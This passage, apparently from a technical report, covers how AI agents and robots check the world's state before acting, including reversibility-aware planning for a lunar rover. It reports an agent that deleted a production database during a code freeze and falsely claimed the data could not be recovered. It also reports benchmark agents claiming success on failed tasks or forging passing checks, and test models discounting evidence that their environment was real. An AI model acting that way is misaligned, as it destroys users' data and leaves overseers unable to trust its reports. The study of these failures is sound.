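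Lemkin shared one of the false assumptions. According to SaaStr's account, he and his colleagues never imagined that the preview and live versions of their software used a single database. The agent also had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it had no good basis for telling Lemkin that the data was gone. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin found the restore function worked after all.

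Better information might not have prevented the deletion, because the freeze prohibited changes regardless of what the database contained. Obeying the freeze would have kept the data safe even if all the agent's beliefs were wrong. The case is therefore better evidence about disobedience than about sensing. The exception is the false claim about recovery, which could have made Lemkin give up on data he could still restore.

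Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent as saying it "panicked instead of thinking". This doesn't establish why it acted, because a language model can produce a plausible account of an error without any record of what caused it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did confirm the deletion and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. That separation makes a mistaken belief about the database much less harmful, but it doesn't stop an agent from ignoring a code freeze.

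### When the prompt describes the wrong world

An agent's prompt, the text that sets its task, can also misinform it about the state it acts on. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents from its cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet. Anthropic found that the models tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real.

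Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then finds independent clues that are each ten times as likely in the real world. Its confidence should fall to 91% after one clue, 50% after two and 9% after three. If it explains away each clue separately, it stays 99% sure however many checks it makes. Anthropic treats this as biased reasoning and a form of misalignment, not just a lack of information.

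### How often agents report success without having it

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents that had failed a task claimed to have completed it. The largest set of runs came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. A program compares the final database with the correct one, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent reports. The runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

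| Type of request | Runs | Failed runs | Failures reported as success | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state, for example by reporting whether a phone now had a connection. Advani thinks this second observer may explain the low figure, but cautions that one such setting can't establish the cause. The telecom tasks may differ from the others in other ways.

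Advani's second benchmark, AppWorld, tests agents on personal apps such as email, calendars and payments. Agents recorded success in 76% of the 1,879 failed runs where they gave an explicit verdict. These runs used older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and Advani left out two agent designs that recorded success whenever they finished. The agents often used their sensors to read data, but then changed nothing and claimed to be done without checking the result.

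Having a second language model read the transcript is a poor substitute for checking the database. Advani asked five models to judge the tau2-bench runs, and the best combination of model and instructions scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages. A simple classifier trained on labelled runs scored 0.83 on new tasks. It can help choose which transcripts to review, but it still makes many errors.

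### Tests that do the checking

Coding agents have an advantage because their environment often checks their work automatically. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that these agents overlooked the error while reasoning in 76% of cases, yet solved 72% of tasks because failing tests and error messages exposed the mistakes. Agents that operate ordinary computer programs usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks. They got much less feedback from their environment on whether a correction had worked.

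Tests can also miss errors. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent systems and confirmed 170 silent failures, or about one run in six. Most involved code that passed its tests but broke security requirements. The tasks came from two collections focused on security, so the rate for ordinary programming could be quite different. A test result is also worthless if the agent can fake it. *Locating Hidden Failures* describes agents that forged a passing check, mostly in open-ended tasks with no automatic check to expose them.

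Some agents recheck the state before acting. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested what happened when someone else edited a file while an agent was working on it. In all 99 valid runs, the agent kept the other person's edit by rereading the file or adding to the end of it. In another 30 runs, a false date in a file had no effect because the agents ran the command that returns the real date.

No failures in 99 runs is a good result, but it is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The protection came almost entirely from how the models behaved. Of the three tools in the study, only Claude Code's built-in file editor blocked a write when the file had changed since the agent last read it, and an ordinary shell command bypassed that safeguard.

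### Trusting old notes

Agents rely more heavily on outdated written instructions. Many programmers keep a file for agents in each project that describes how the code is organized and how to test it, and the coding tool loads it at the start of every session. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) put one outdated line into such files and gave Claude Code bugs to fix.

| Subject of the outdated line | Runs that followed it |
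|---|---|
| Command for running the tests | 78 of 80 |
| Procedure for a task | 55 of 80 |
| Location of the code | 0 of 84 |

The agents ignored the wrong location because they found the right file within two calls. But they always had to run the tests, and the outdated line gave them a command for that. When the researchers corrected the line, no run took the outdated path.

Noticing a contradiction doesn't always change what an agent does. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), 90% of 720 choices by Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI matched an outdated instruction file, and 4% matched the existing code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but followed the file in 86% of its choices in those runs.

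The agent may be right to follow the file. If the file specifies a naming style, the owner may want new code to use it even though the old code doesn't. But a line about which test command works describes the state, and the agent can check it. Relying on an old note is riskier when the note concerns something hard to repair. *StateWise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that overwrites the history of a shared branch of code because its memory wrongly lists the branch as unprotected.

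### Deciding whether a check is worth its price

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether agents gather information sensibly when each step reduces the reward. In the simplest task, a prize is in one of several boxes. The agent can commit to a box straight away or first open one, which multiplies the final reward by a factor γ. With two boxes, this resembles the delivery robot's choice between two doors. An agent that is 80% sure of one box should open a box before committing only if γ is above 0.8.

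Their coding task is more realistic. An agent has to read a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which quotation mark the file uses, or whether to skip a header row. It can test each of these separately or run its code and see what happens. Ding and colleagues trained a small program to guess these properties from the file name, and it was right 67% of the time for each one. If the three guesses are independent, all of them are right about 30% of the time.

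If each small test multiplies the reward by 0.95, and one failed run gives enough information to fix the code, the best choice depends on how much running the code reduces the reward.

| Factor for each run of the code | Test all three properties, then run | Run at once and fix if needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

Always testing first, or always running first, is therefore wrong in one of these cases. Ding and colleagues found that agents did not learn to adapt well from prompting or ordinary reinforcement learning alone. The agents chose better when they were given estimates of the relevant probabilities, and even Qwen3-8B, a small model, could then follow the best policy in the box task. This suggests that the models could judge whether a check was worthwhile but lacked good estimates of their own uncertainty.

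Results from a third task, answering factual questions with an optional search, support this. The model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 62 percentage points on average, and a correction learned from other questions cut the gap to 3 points. An agent that overstates its confidence this much will skip searches it needs, for the same reason the overconfident robot skipped its second look at a door.

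### What it costs to check everything

Agents that checked the state after every action would avoid some of these failures but work much more slowly. A five-second check after each of a hundred actions adds more than eight minutes. The output of each check also stays in the agent's context, which the model processes again at every step. If each check returns 500 tokens, a hundred checks add 50,000 tokens to the context, but the model processes about 2.5 million extra tokens in total. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but it still adds to the bill.

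Most of those checks would save very little time. Suppose a command fails silently once in 1,000 times and the mistake takes five minutes to repair. A check would save 0.3 seconds on average, so even a one-second listing is not worthwhile when we compare the value of measuring with the time it takes, as we did for robots. In the ten-file example, the same listing saved more than five minutes on average because failure was more likely and the agent could not undo the damage.

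Checking state before acting can add very little delay. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested automatic checks on shell commands and code edits. The checks took between microseconds and milliseconds, far less than a call to a language model, and some raised no false alarms. They work only when a program can compare the action with the actual content, for example by confirming that the text an edit will replace is in the file. A program can't as easily confirm that the edit is what the user wanted.

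Which checks an agent runs matters as much as how many it runs. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a wrong action can pass every check that looks only for confirmation. If a user asks an agent to send a contract to Alex, finding an Alex in the address book seems to confirm the choice, but searching for a second Alex could show that it is wrong. In the paper's method, the agent looks for such evidence against an action before it changes anything.

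Even a large set of checks covers only the failures someone has thought of. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviewed eight weeks of incidents in one working agent system with thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks. These tests and checks stopped 87% of known incidents from recurring but prevented none of the new ones. A person reading the system's output was the best detector.

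## Sensing before actions that cannot be undone

A system can avoid most of the delay of constant checking by requiring strong evidence only before actions that it can't undo.

Suppose an inventory is wrong one time in ten, and a robot needs 6 seconds to read the label of whatever is in a slot. If it reaches for a spare part in a slot that turns out to be empty, it loses 30 seconds. Relying on the inventory then loses 3 seconds on average, which is less than the 6 seconds needed to read the label, so the robot should skip reading it. If the robot instead hands over the wrong cargo and can't get it back, it may waste an hour of work. Relying on the inventory then loses 6 minutes on average, so the robot should read the label first.

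A planner could make this comparison for every fact, but it would need good estimates of every probability and loss. Sorting actions by whether the system can undo them is cruder but needs much less information.

### Two rules that treat all actions alike

FF-Replan acts on its assumptions, whatever the action, and replans after an unexpected result. The K-replanner, described by Bonet and Geffner in *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning* (2011), also plans on assumptions but acts only on verified facts. It carries out each plan only up to the first observation that can test an assumption. For example, a robot looking for a ball may plan as if the ball were in the next room. It drives there and looks, but tries to pick up the ball only if the ball is there.

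Bonet and Geffner proved that the K-replanner reaches its goal if the uncertainty has a certain simple form and the robot can get from any reachable state to any other. In their tests, it solved 462 of 545 problems within the limits on time and memory. They also warn that planning on optimistic assumptions can be a bad idea when the robot can't back up. Suppose the next room has a door that locks behind the robot. The robot can verify that the door is open, go through, find no ball and be stuck, even though every precondition for going through was true.

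### What counts as irreversible

Huang and colleagues define irreversibility relative to what the robot can do. Write Reach(s′) for all the states that the robot can get to from state s′ using only reversible actions that work as intended. An action is irreversible if

s ∉ Reach(s′)

for every state s in which the robot may take the action, and every different state s′ that the action can lead to. In other words, the robot can never get back to where it was. At their simulated Moon base, this applies to two actions: handing over cargo, and removing a module from a unit that is still powered.

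Because the definition says "for every", an action counts as reversible even if the robot can undo it in only some states. Removing a module would be such an action, because it damages the connector only when the unit has power. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating removal from a powered unit and removal from an unpowered one as separate actions. The rover reads the unit's power state before each action to determine which of the two it is about to take.

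Actions with uncertain results need similar care. In *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, Med, Chrpa and colleagues (2024) give the example of a window that may break when an agent closes it. They classify closing the window as irreversible because the agent can't mend it if it breaks. Under Huang and colleagues' formula, the action would count as reversible because the agent can reopen the window if it doesn't break. A designer who uses the formula should therefore list an action as irreversible if any plausible result is permanent.

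Med and colleagues call an action weakly reversible if the agent has a chance of undoing each of its results, and strongly reversible if the agent is certain to succeed eventually. Opening the window is only weakly reversible, because the agent may break it when closing it.

### The asymmetric rule

In asymmetric knowledge-level replanning, a method from Huang and colleagues, a language model (the planner) proposes actions, and a conventional program (the executor) decides whether the rover may carry them out.

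The executor marks every fact as true, false or undecided, and only measurements can change these marks. After each action, it checks whether the intended effects occurred. If the evidence is inconclusive, for example because the camera can't see where the rover put an item, the executor marks the effect as undecided, even if it was marked true or false before. The planner receives the inventory as a set of hypotheses, and neither the inventory nor the planner's output can change a mark.

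| Rule | Before a reversible action | Before an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| FF-Replan | No precondition is known to be false | No precondition is known to be false |
| K-replanner | Every precondition is verified | Every precondition is verified |
| Asymmetric | No precondition is known to be false | Every precondition is verified |

Under the asymmetric rule, the rover may reach for a spare in an unchecked slot but may not hand over cargo at an unchecked destination. It gets only one unverified attempt per guess. If that attempt fails, the executor requires a measurement before the rover relies on the same fact again.

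When the planner proposes an irreversible action with undecided preconditions, the executor looks for the cheapest set of measurements that would settle all of them. If U is the set of undecided facts and t is the present time, it minimizes

c(σ₁) + c(σ₂) + … + c(σₖ),

where c(σ) is the time that measurement σ takes. Together the measurements must cover every fact in U, and each must start before its own deadline.

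For example, the rover can hand over cargo only if it has the right item and the destination is free. It can check the destination by reading a label there, which takes 5.7 seconds. To identify an item it already holds, it has to put the item down, read its label and pick it up again, which takes 153.6 seconds. If both facts are uncertain, the fastest set of checks takes 159.3 seconds.

*Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) proved that pursuing goals with minimum sensing costs is PSPACE-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Huang and colleagues' executor can try every combination of measurements because an irreversible action at the base has few undecided preconditions.

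### A lunar repair with a deadline

In one of the simulated missions, a power unit near the Moon's south pole trips its breaker. The rover presses the reset button without checking anything first, because a failed reset wastes only seconds. The breaker trips again because a module inside the unit has failed. The inventory lists one spare, but it no longer works. The only working modules are in a neighbouring unit that is still powered, so removing one is irreversible, and flight rules require permission from Earth to do it.

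The executor treats permission as another undecided precondition, which it can settle only by sending a request to Earth. The signal takes 4.27 seconds each way, including relays, and the controllers' review takes 300 seconds, so a request takes 2 × 4.27 + 300 = 308.5 seconds. In the harder version of the mission, Earth sets 925 seconds after the start and does not rise again for 13.4 days. To get an answer before Earth sets, the rover must send its request within 925 − 308.5 = 616.5 seconds of the start.

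The order of measurements matters near the deadline. If the rover also needs to read a label at 612 seconds and does so before contacting Earth, it finishes at 617.7 seconds, too late to send the request. It can do both if it sends the request first.

While waiting for the reply, the rover can take the failed module out of the tripped unit, because that unit has no power. If Earth gives permission, the rover moves a good module across and resets the breaker.

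Huang and colleagues ran the harder version three times. In two runs, the system sent the request in time, received permission and completed the repair. In the third, the language model proposed the request at 723.5 seconds, 107 seconds too late. The executor stopped in what Huang and colleagues call a certified hold, which includes a record of the blocked action and a proof that no method requiring the same evidence could still carry it out on this mission. The proof applies only from that moment on, because the rover could have completed the repair if the request had come earlier.

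### Three guarantees and their assumptions

Huang and colleagues prove three theorems about the method.

**Safety.** The rover never carries out an irreversible action with a false precondition, no matter what the planner proposes or how wrong the inventory is. The executor starts with true facts and adds only correct measurements, so everything it marks as true is true. This assumes that conclusive measurements are always right, that actions change only what the model lists, and that facts outside the equipment's telemetry change only through the rover's own actions. The theorem covers only listed preconditions, so it would not protect a robot from the door that locks behind it if nobody had listed the lock.

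**Time.** Any method that acts only on verified facts needs a certain minimum time to verify them before an irreversible action. The executor's fastest set of readings matches this minimum unless an ordinary action could settle a fact faster than a sensor. In the physics simulation, 17 of the 19 sets before irreversible actions matched it, each with a single label reading. But the theorem doesn't limit the time the rover needs to get into position. In one delivery, the rover had already picked up the cargo when it needed a 5.7-second reading that required an empty gripper. Putting the cargo back, reading the label and picking the cargo up again took more than 480 seconds. A planner that read labels before loading would avoid most of this delay.

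**Completion.** Every run ends either with the goal verified or in a certified hold. This guarantee holds only if each action has some chance of working and of giving conclusive evidence, a valid plan always remains, and the planner always finds one. Every fact other than Earth's permission and those in the telemetry must also have a sensor without a deadline. Nobody can prove that a language model always finds a valid plan, so this guarantee is much weaker in practice than the first.

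### What the simulations found

Huang and colleagues first tested the rules with a search program that planned missions in a simplified random world, which allowed many thousands of trials. They then tested them with a language model that controlled a rover in a physics simulation. In both tests, all three rules ran on the same executor and differed only in when they allowed an action, so the results don't measure how the original FF-Replan and K-replanner programs perform.

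A hazardous action here is an irreversible one with a false precondition. The asymmetric rule led to none in 21,000 random trials with correct observations, including trials in which every inventory entry was wrong. The safety theorem predicts this result, so the trials mainly show that the software applies the rule correctly. The K-replanner rule also led to no hazardous actions, so allowing guesses before reversible actions did not make the rover less safe.

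To find out why the FF-Replan rule led to a hazardous action in 7% of the same trials, Huang and colleagues replayed all 2,033 hazardous trials under this rule, including some with faulty observations. In 1,405 of them, the false precondition had not been checked. In another 616, a check had been inconclusive. A false inventory entry was responsible in only 12. The main danger was therefore that the rule accepts any precondition not known to be false, rather than that the records were wrong.

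The language model made similar mistakes in the physics simulation. Across 58 runs under the asymmetric rule, the executor withheld 23 irreversible actions whose preconditions were undecided. The researchers had inserted four of these actions, and the model had proposed the other 19. Under the FF-Replan rule, the rover carried out all 21 such actions in 36 runs, and eight were hazardous. In six of those, it handed over cargo at an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover couldn't pick it up.

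The next table covers nine missions with faults, wrong records or blocked destinations. Each rule had three runs per mission.

| | Asymmetric | K-replanner | FF-Replan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 25 of 27 | 25 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Median time, relative to the fastest run on the same mission | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Median mission time | 991 s | 1,098 s | 801 s |
| Median number of physical actions | 24 | 32 | 21 |

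The asymmetric rule is clearly faster than the K-replanner rule, mostly because the K-replanner rule adds movements around its extra measurements before reversible actions. Those measurements themselves took only 69 seconds across all 27 runs. The asymmetric rule has a slightly better median relative time than FF-Replan, but FF-Replan has a much lower median mission time, partly because it skips checks that require long detours.

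Requiring a robot to check everything before it acts can also leave it stuck. In some random trials under the K-replanner rule, the rover didn't know what its gripper held. It needed an empty gripper to read labels, but it couldn't put the item down without verifying that a stand was free. The asymmetric rule lets it try a stand, because it can pick the item up again.

The system using the asymmetric rule completed 20 of 21 runs on the seven missions with unexpected obstacles or faults. Two conventional systems that followed prepared procedures or models completed none of the seven. After engineers revised them for six of the missions, one completed four and the other six. But most of the original advantage probably came from the language model's ability to find new repairs, since systems using the other two rules had the same model and succeeded almost as often. On routine deliveries, the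 conventional systems were much faster, with median times of 464 and 471 seconds against 1,201.

These times exclude calls to the language model, because the mission clock stopped during each one. A typical call took 16 seconds, so 38 calls would use up the 616.5 seconds available for asking Earth, and the median run under the asymmetric rule made 47 calls. With the clock running, the safety guarantee would still hold, but more runs could miss the deadline.

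### When an observation is wrong

The safety theorem no longer applies if sensors make mistakes, so Huang and colleagues introduced errors into some observations. With error rates of up to 2%, no hazardous action occurred in 5,000 trials. Hazardous actions occurred in 2 of 1,000 trials at an error rate of 5%, and in 4 of 1,000 at 10%. They stay rare because a wrong observation causes a hazard only if it makes a false precondition of an irreversible action look true.

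In the physics simulation, 40 of 5,537 sensor values (0.72%) were wrong. This is well below 2%, but the error rate varied widely by type of reading. Label readings were wrong 0.57% of the time, while the camera that checks whether the gripper holds an item was wrong in 3 of 64 readings (4.7%). The random trials also assumed independent errors, and Huang and colleagues name correlated visual errors as a subject for future tests.

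Marking facts only as true, false or undecided also hides how strong the evidence is. Suppose a label reading is wrong 0.57% of the time, whether the stand is free or occupied. If stands are free nine times in ten, a "free" reading leaves a 0.06% chance that the stand is occupied. If they are free only one time in ten, that chance is 5%. The executor marks the stand as free in both cases. A second "free" reading with independent errors would cut the 5% to about 0.03%. A designer could therefore require two readings before an irreversible action when the first result is surprising.

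A correct observation can also become outdated. The executor rereads the equipment's telemetry before every action, but it assumes that nobody else moves the cargo. If a second rover puts a crate on the stand after the first has read its label, the first may still hand over its cargo there. At a base with several robots, the executor would have to either reserve the stand or check it again immediately before the handover.

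### When the label is wrong

Each action's label determines how much evidence the executor requires, so a wrong label can remove the protection entirely. For example, Huang and colleagues class picking up and placing items as reversible, but in their runs the rover dropped an item in 10 of 196 such actions. In five runs under the asymmetric rule, an item ended up off any stand, and the rover had no way to pick it up from the ground. No hazardous action occurred by their definition, but the planner abandoned the mission.

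A rover can usually undo a drive by reversing, but sometimes it gets stuck. In 2009 the Mars rover Spirit broke through a crust of soil and sank in, and months of recovery commands failed to free it. A rover's planner should label driving on firm ground as reversible and driving on thin crust as possibly irreversible, but it can do so only if the rover can tell the two surfaces apart.

Computers can't generate all the labels either. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) explains that deciding whether one fixed sequence of moderate length always undoes an action is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all large cases. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) found that no program can answer some of these questions for general action templates.

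*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* tested automatic methods on 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. The methods showed that 158 were irreversible and 900 were at least possibly reversible, but could not classify the other 813. They found a way to undo the action with a guaranteed limit on the cost for only 383. A designer who also treats every unclassified action as irreversible would require full verification for 52% of the actions. That is safer than guessing, but it loses much of the speed that the asymmetric rule is meant to provide.

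Labels for software tools are also unreliable. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 tools on a five-level scale of how well an agent can recover from using them. They could compare 481 of these ratings with the tools' own safety labels, and 118 differed. In 20 cases, the label would have let an agent proceed where the rating required approval, and in 41 cases the reverse was true.

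Neither set of labels is a reliable standard. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. This is weak evidence about how many labels are wrong, but it suggests that people applying the same scale can disagree about what "undo" means.

Their experiments give clearer evidence that undoing an action can go wrong. When an agent restores a file from a saved copy, it also deletes anything a colleague has added since. In Git, a program that tracks versions of code, the documented way to undo a saved version did not restore the record of an unfinished merge. An undo function should therefore first check whether anything else has changed. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the recovery steps before an action and shows them to the person approving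 it, who can then judge whether the steps would work.

Reversible actions can still do harm, as Waghmare and Sufi point out. A building robot that cuts the power to a hospital ward can switch it back on, but a patient on a ventilator may die in the meantime. Such an action needs verified preconditions even though the robot can undo it.

Designers can also reduce the number of irreversible actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that better tools can make an action easier to undo after the agent has taken it, while a better planner can't. For example, a file system could move deleted files to a recovery folder, and an agent could wait until the end of its task to send a message.

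### When reversible steps add up

A robot that can undo every step can in principle undo any number of them by working backwards, but it can't recover the time or energy it has used. In the lunar repair, ten wrong guesses of 60 seconds each would leave only 16.5 seconds to send the request to Earth. The limit of one unverified attempt per guess stops the rover from repeating the same guess endlessly, but not from making a long series of different wrong guesses. A planner could reduce this risk by sending the request as soon as it might need permission, since the rover can keep working while it waits.

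The costs of undoing actions also add up. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* describes a shopping agent that can remove an item from its cart at a cost of 1 unit. Once an order has shipped, returning the item costs 10, and finding it again and putting it back in the cart costs another 2. The total of 12 is the best case, because the item may be unavailable each time the agent tries to add it. Even if the agent is certain to recover eventually, there may be no limit on the cost of doing so. If a designer allows up to 12 units per action, undoing twenty actions could cost 240, so the agent also needs a limit on the total.

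Steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. For example, an agent that reads a private file and then opens a web address containing the file's contents has disclosed them permanently. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that treats any action that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs in which attackers had manipulated an agent. In all 29 runs where they could identify a harmful action, the guard would have asked for approval first. A simpler rule, which asked before any action that writes data, would have done so in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the simpler rule made 1,895 requests and the guard made nine more. All 11 harmful actions that only the guard would have flagged involved web pages, so the result may not extend to other ways of leaking data.

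Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. *Look Before You Leap* argues that refusing a valid action is recoverable, while carrying out a wrong one may not be. This is usually true of file edits. But if the rover waits too long to contact Earth, it must wait 13.4 days for another chance, and a drone that hovers while it checks its landing site may run out of power. The executor should therefore treat a missed deadline as a possible irreversible loss.

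### Confirming a result or abstaining

Huang and colleagues' safety theorem assumes that every conclusive measurement is right. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Certified Task-Conditioned Active Observability*, instead limit how often a system may be wrong. Their system, called an observer, takes measurements after an operation to confirm what state the operation produced, then either gives an answer or abstains. For every possible state in the model, the probability of a wrong answer must be at most α and the probability of abstaining at most β.

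They define task-conditioned active observability complexity as the lowest average measurement cost, in the least favourable state, at which the observer can stay within both limits. "Task-conditioned" means that the observer distinguishes only between states whose differences matter for the task. For example, a rover with cargo to deliver needs to know whether a stand is free, but not which of five crates is occupying it.

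If actions and sensors are free of random errors, the observer can choose each measurement in light of the results so far. Write S for the set of states that are still possible. The lowest worst-case cost is then

D(S) = the minimum over measurements a of [c(a) + the maximum over results y of D(S after result y)],

and D(S) is zero once every remaining state calls for the same answer. In the cargo example, the observer would check the destination first. If it is occupied, the rover can't hand over anything, and the observer can stop after 5.7 seconds. If the destination is free, the observer also has to identify the cargo, for the full 159.3 seconds.

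No amount of measuring is enough if two sealed crates call for different answers but look the same to every sensor. Suppose α is 1% and β is 10%. The observer must then answer correctly at least 89% of the time for the first crate. Because it can't tell the crates apart, it will also give that answer at least 89% of the time for the second crate, where it is wrong. More generally, no observer can meet the limits for two such crates if 2α + β is less than 1. The designer must allow more abstentions, accept more errors or add a sensor that can distinguish the crates.

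Zhang and Xu tested an observer on 2,000 simulated operations with unreliable sensors. To save computation, it considered only a shortlist of likely states, which cut the number of candidates by 86%. It confirmed 1,999 operations correctly and abstained on the other. With the full list, it confirmed all 2,000. Leaving the true state off the shortlist can cause more abstentions but does not raise the limit on wrong answers, because the observer confirms its choice with new measurements. If it reused the earlier readings, the same chance error could both suggest a state and appear to confirm it.

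Even with no wrong answers in 2,000 operations, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.15%. The observer also took about 99 sensor readings per operation. That may be acceptable for an electronic sensor that takes milliseconds per reading, but 99 of the rover's 153.6-second cargo checks would take more than four hours.

The two methods could work together. An executor could require a limit on the probability of a wrong answer for each precondition of an irreversible action. With three preconditions and a limit of 0.1% for each, the probability of acting on a wrong answer is at most 0.3%. The errors don't have to be independent, but each limit must hold whatever happened in the earlier tests. If dust that caused one wrong reading makes the next one wrong half the time, the 0.1% limit does not hold for the second test.

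Zhang and Xu's guarantees also require a finite list of possible states and a correct model of how those states change, so the guarantees don't cover faults the model omits. Abstaining has a drawback too. In one of Huang and colleagues' runs, the rover had completed its task, but the executor did not report success because it couldn't obtain the evidence to verify it.

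## Choosing sensors, setting operating limits and planning for their loss

If two sealed crates look the same to all of a system's sensors, no planner can tell them apart, and the system needs a different sensor. The designer's choice of sensors therefore determines much of what the system can know. The designer also has to decide the conditions in which the system may operate and what it should do when its sensors are no longer good enough.

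### Where to put the sensors

*What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) formulates the choice of sensors as a mathematical problem. Its first example is a grid of nine squares.

| 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 (goal) |

An agent starts at random on any square except the goal and moves one square per step. A sensor tells the agent when it is in that sensor's square. With a sensor in every square, the agent reaches the goal in 2.25 steps on average. Two sensors in squares 2 and 5 give the same average, because the agent can move down when a sensor detects it and right otherwise. Sensors in squares 1 and 2 are worse because the agent can't distinguish square 5, where it should move down, from square 7, where it should move right.

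The general version is the optimal observability problem. Given an MDP, a budget B and a threshold τ, the task is to decide whether a designer can assign each state one of at most B labels so that an agent that sees only the labels can reach its goal at an expected cost of at most τ.

No program can answer this question correctly in every case. Even when the sensors are fixed, there are infinitely many plans to consider, because an agent may use everything it has observed so far and its run has no time limit. Earlier work had proved that no program can always determine whether any of these plans meets a given threshold. Konsta and colleagues showed how to turn any such planning question into a question about choosing sensors. A program that could always choose the sensors could therefore also answer every planning question, which is impossible.

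The problem becomes solvable if the agent has no memory and acts only on the current label. If the agent must also take the same action every time it sees a given label, the problem is NP-complete, so finding a solution may still take very long. Konsta and colleagues also proved that the problem is solvable when a memoryless agent may choose its actions at random, with fixed odds for each label.

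Ruling out memory can make a sensor look worse than it is. Suppose an agent is in a row of five squares with the goal in the middle, and every move succeeds. The table gives the average number of steps for two sensors, each with two possible readings.

| What the sensor reports | Fixed rule, no memory | Best random rule, no memory | Best plan with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the goal (left or right) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
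| Distance from the goal (1 or 2) | Never arrives from at least half of the squares | 5 | 2.25 |

With the distance sensor, an agent with memory can try one direction and learn from the next reading which side it is on. A robot that keeps a belief can manage with any set of sensors that is good enough for a memoryless agent, and may also manage with some that are not.

### Larger problems and missing spares

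In *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (May 2026), Zvizdenco, Veiga Bosquetti and colleagues solved the memoryless versions for much larger problems. Their fastest method first solves the known-state problem and lists the best actions in each square. In the nine-square grid, the best actions are right or down in squares 0, 1, 3 and 4, only down in 2 and 5, and only right in 6 and 7. The method then groups squares with identical lists and merges groups until the number of labels fits the budget, first trying mergers in which all the squares share a best action. Squares 0, 1, 3 and 4 share "down" with squares 2 and 5, so two labels are enough.

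For agents that may act at random, this raised the largest solvable grid from 400 squares to 100,489. It solved a 20-by-20 grid in 0.006 seconds, compared with 19 seconds for the original program. The method doesn't directly solve the related problem of deciding which squares get a location sensor. For that problem, with fixed rules, rewriting the equations raised the largest solvable grid from 225 squares to 10,000.

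The largest results that Zvizdenco and colleagues report require enough labels for the agent to do as well as if it knew its exact state. With one label fewer, their largest grid has 49 squares. A designer with a tight budget faces this harder problem. The method also never splits a group of squares, which makes it miss a solution in one of the paper's examples.

Both studies assume that sensors never fail or give wrong readings. A set with the fewest possible sensors has no spares, so losing one can be serious. If the sensor in square 5 of the nine-square grid fails, the agent gets no reading there and keeps moving right into the wall. It never reaches the goal from six of the eight starting squares.

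A timer solves this problem. Suppose the agent moves down whenever it has moved right twice without a reading. With the sensor in square 5 broken, it then always arrives, in 3.4 steps on average. While both sensors work, the timer never runs out and the average stays at 2.25. However, the agent has to count its moves, and this form of memory is not allowed in the solvable versions of the problem. A designer can use the mathematics to find a small set of sensors, then remove each one in simulation to see what the agent does without it.

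### Hazards without a broken part

In many of the accidents described earlier, no part was broken. Carmakers deal with faults such as a cut wire or a crashed processor under the standard ISO 26262. A separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022), *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers hazards that remain when every part works as designed.

In the standard, a functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. Koopman applied this term to the Cruise car. A triggering condition is something in the scene that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. For example, if a camera has trouble with low contrast, the triggering condition could be a white lorry ahead when the car is driving towards a low sun. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

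ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the designers know about them. Designers can deal with a known hazardous scenario by improving the sensors or software, or by excluding it from the operating limits. They have to keep searching for unknown ones until they have good reason to believe the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard leaves manufacturers to justify what counts as acceptable and doesn't prescribe a single accident rate.

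Engineers can start with the physics of each sensor and ask what conditions might blind it or produce a false echo. Accident reports suggest further conditions, and simulations can combine them. Ten conditions at five levels each give almost ten million combinations. Fewer than 50 well-chosen tests can cover every pairing of levels from two different conditions, including a white lorry with a low sun, but they may miss a hazard that arises only when three conditions occur together.

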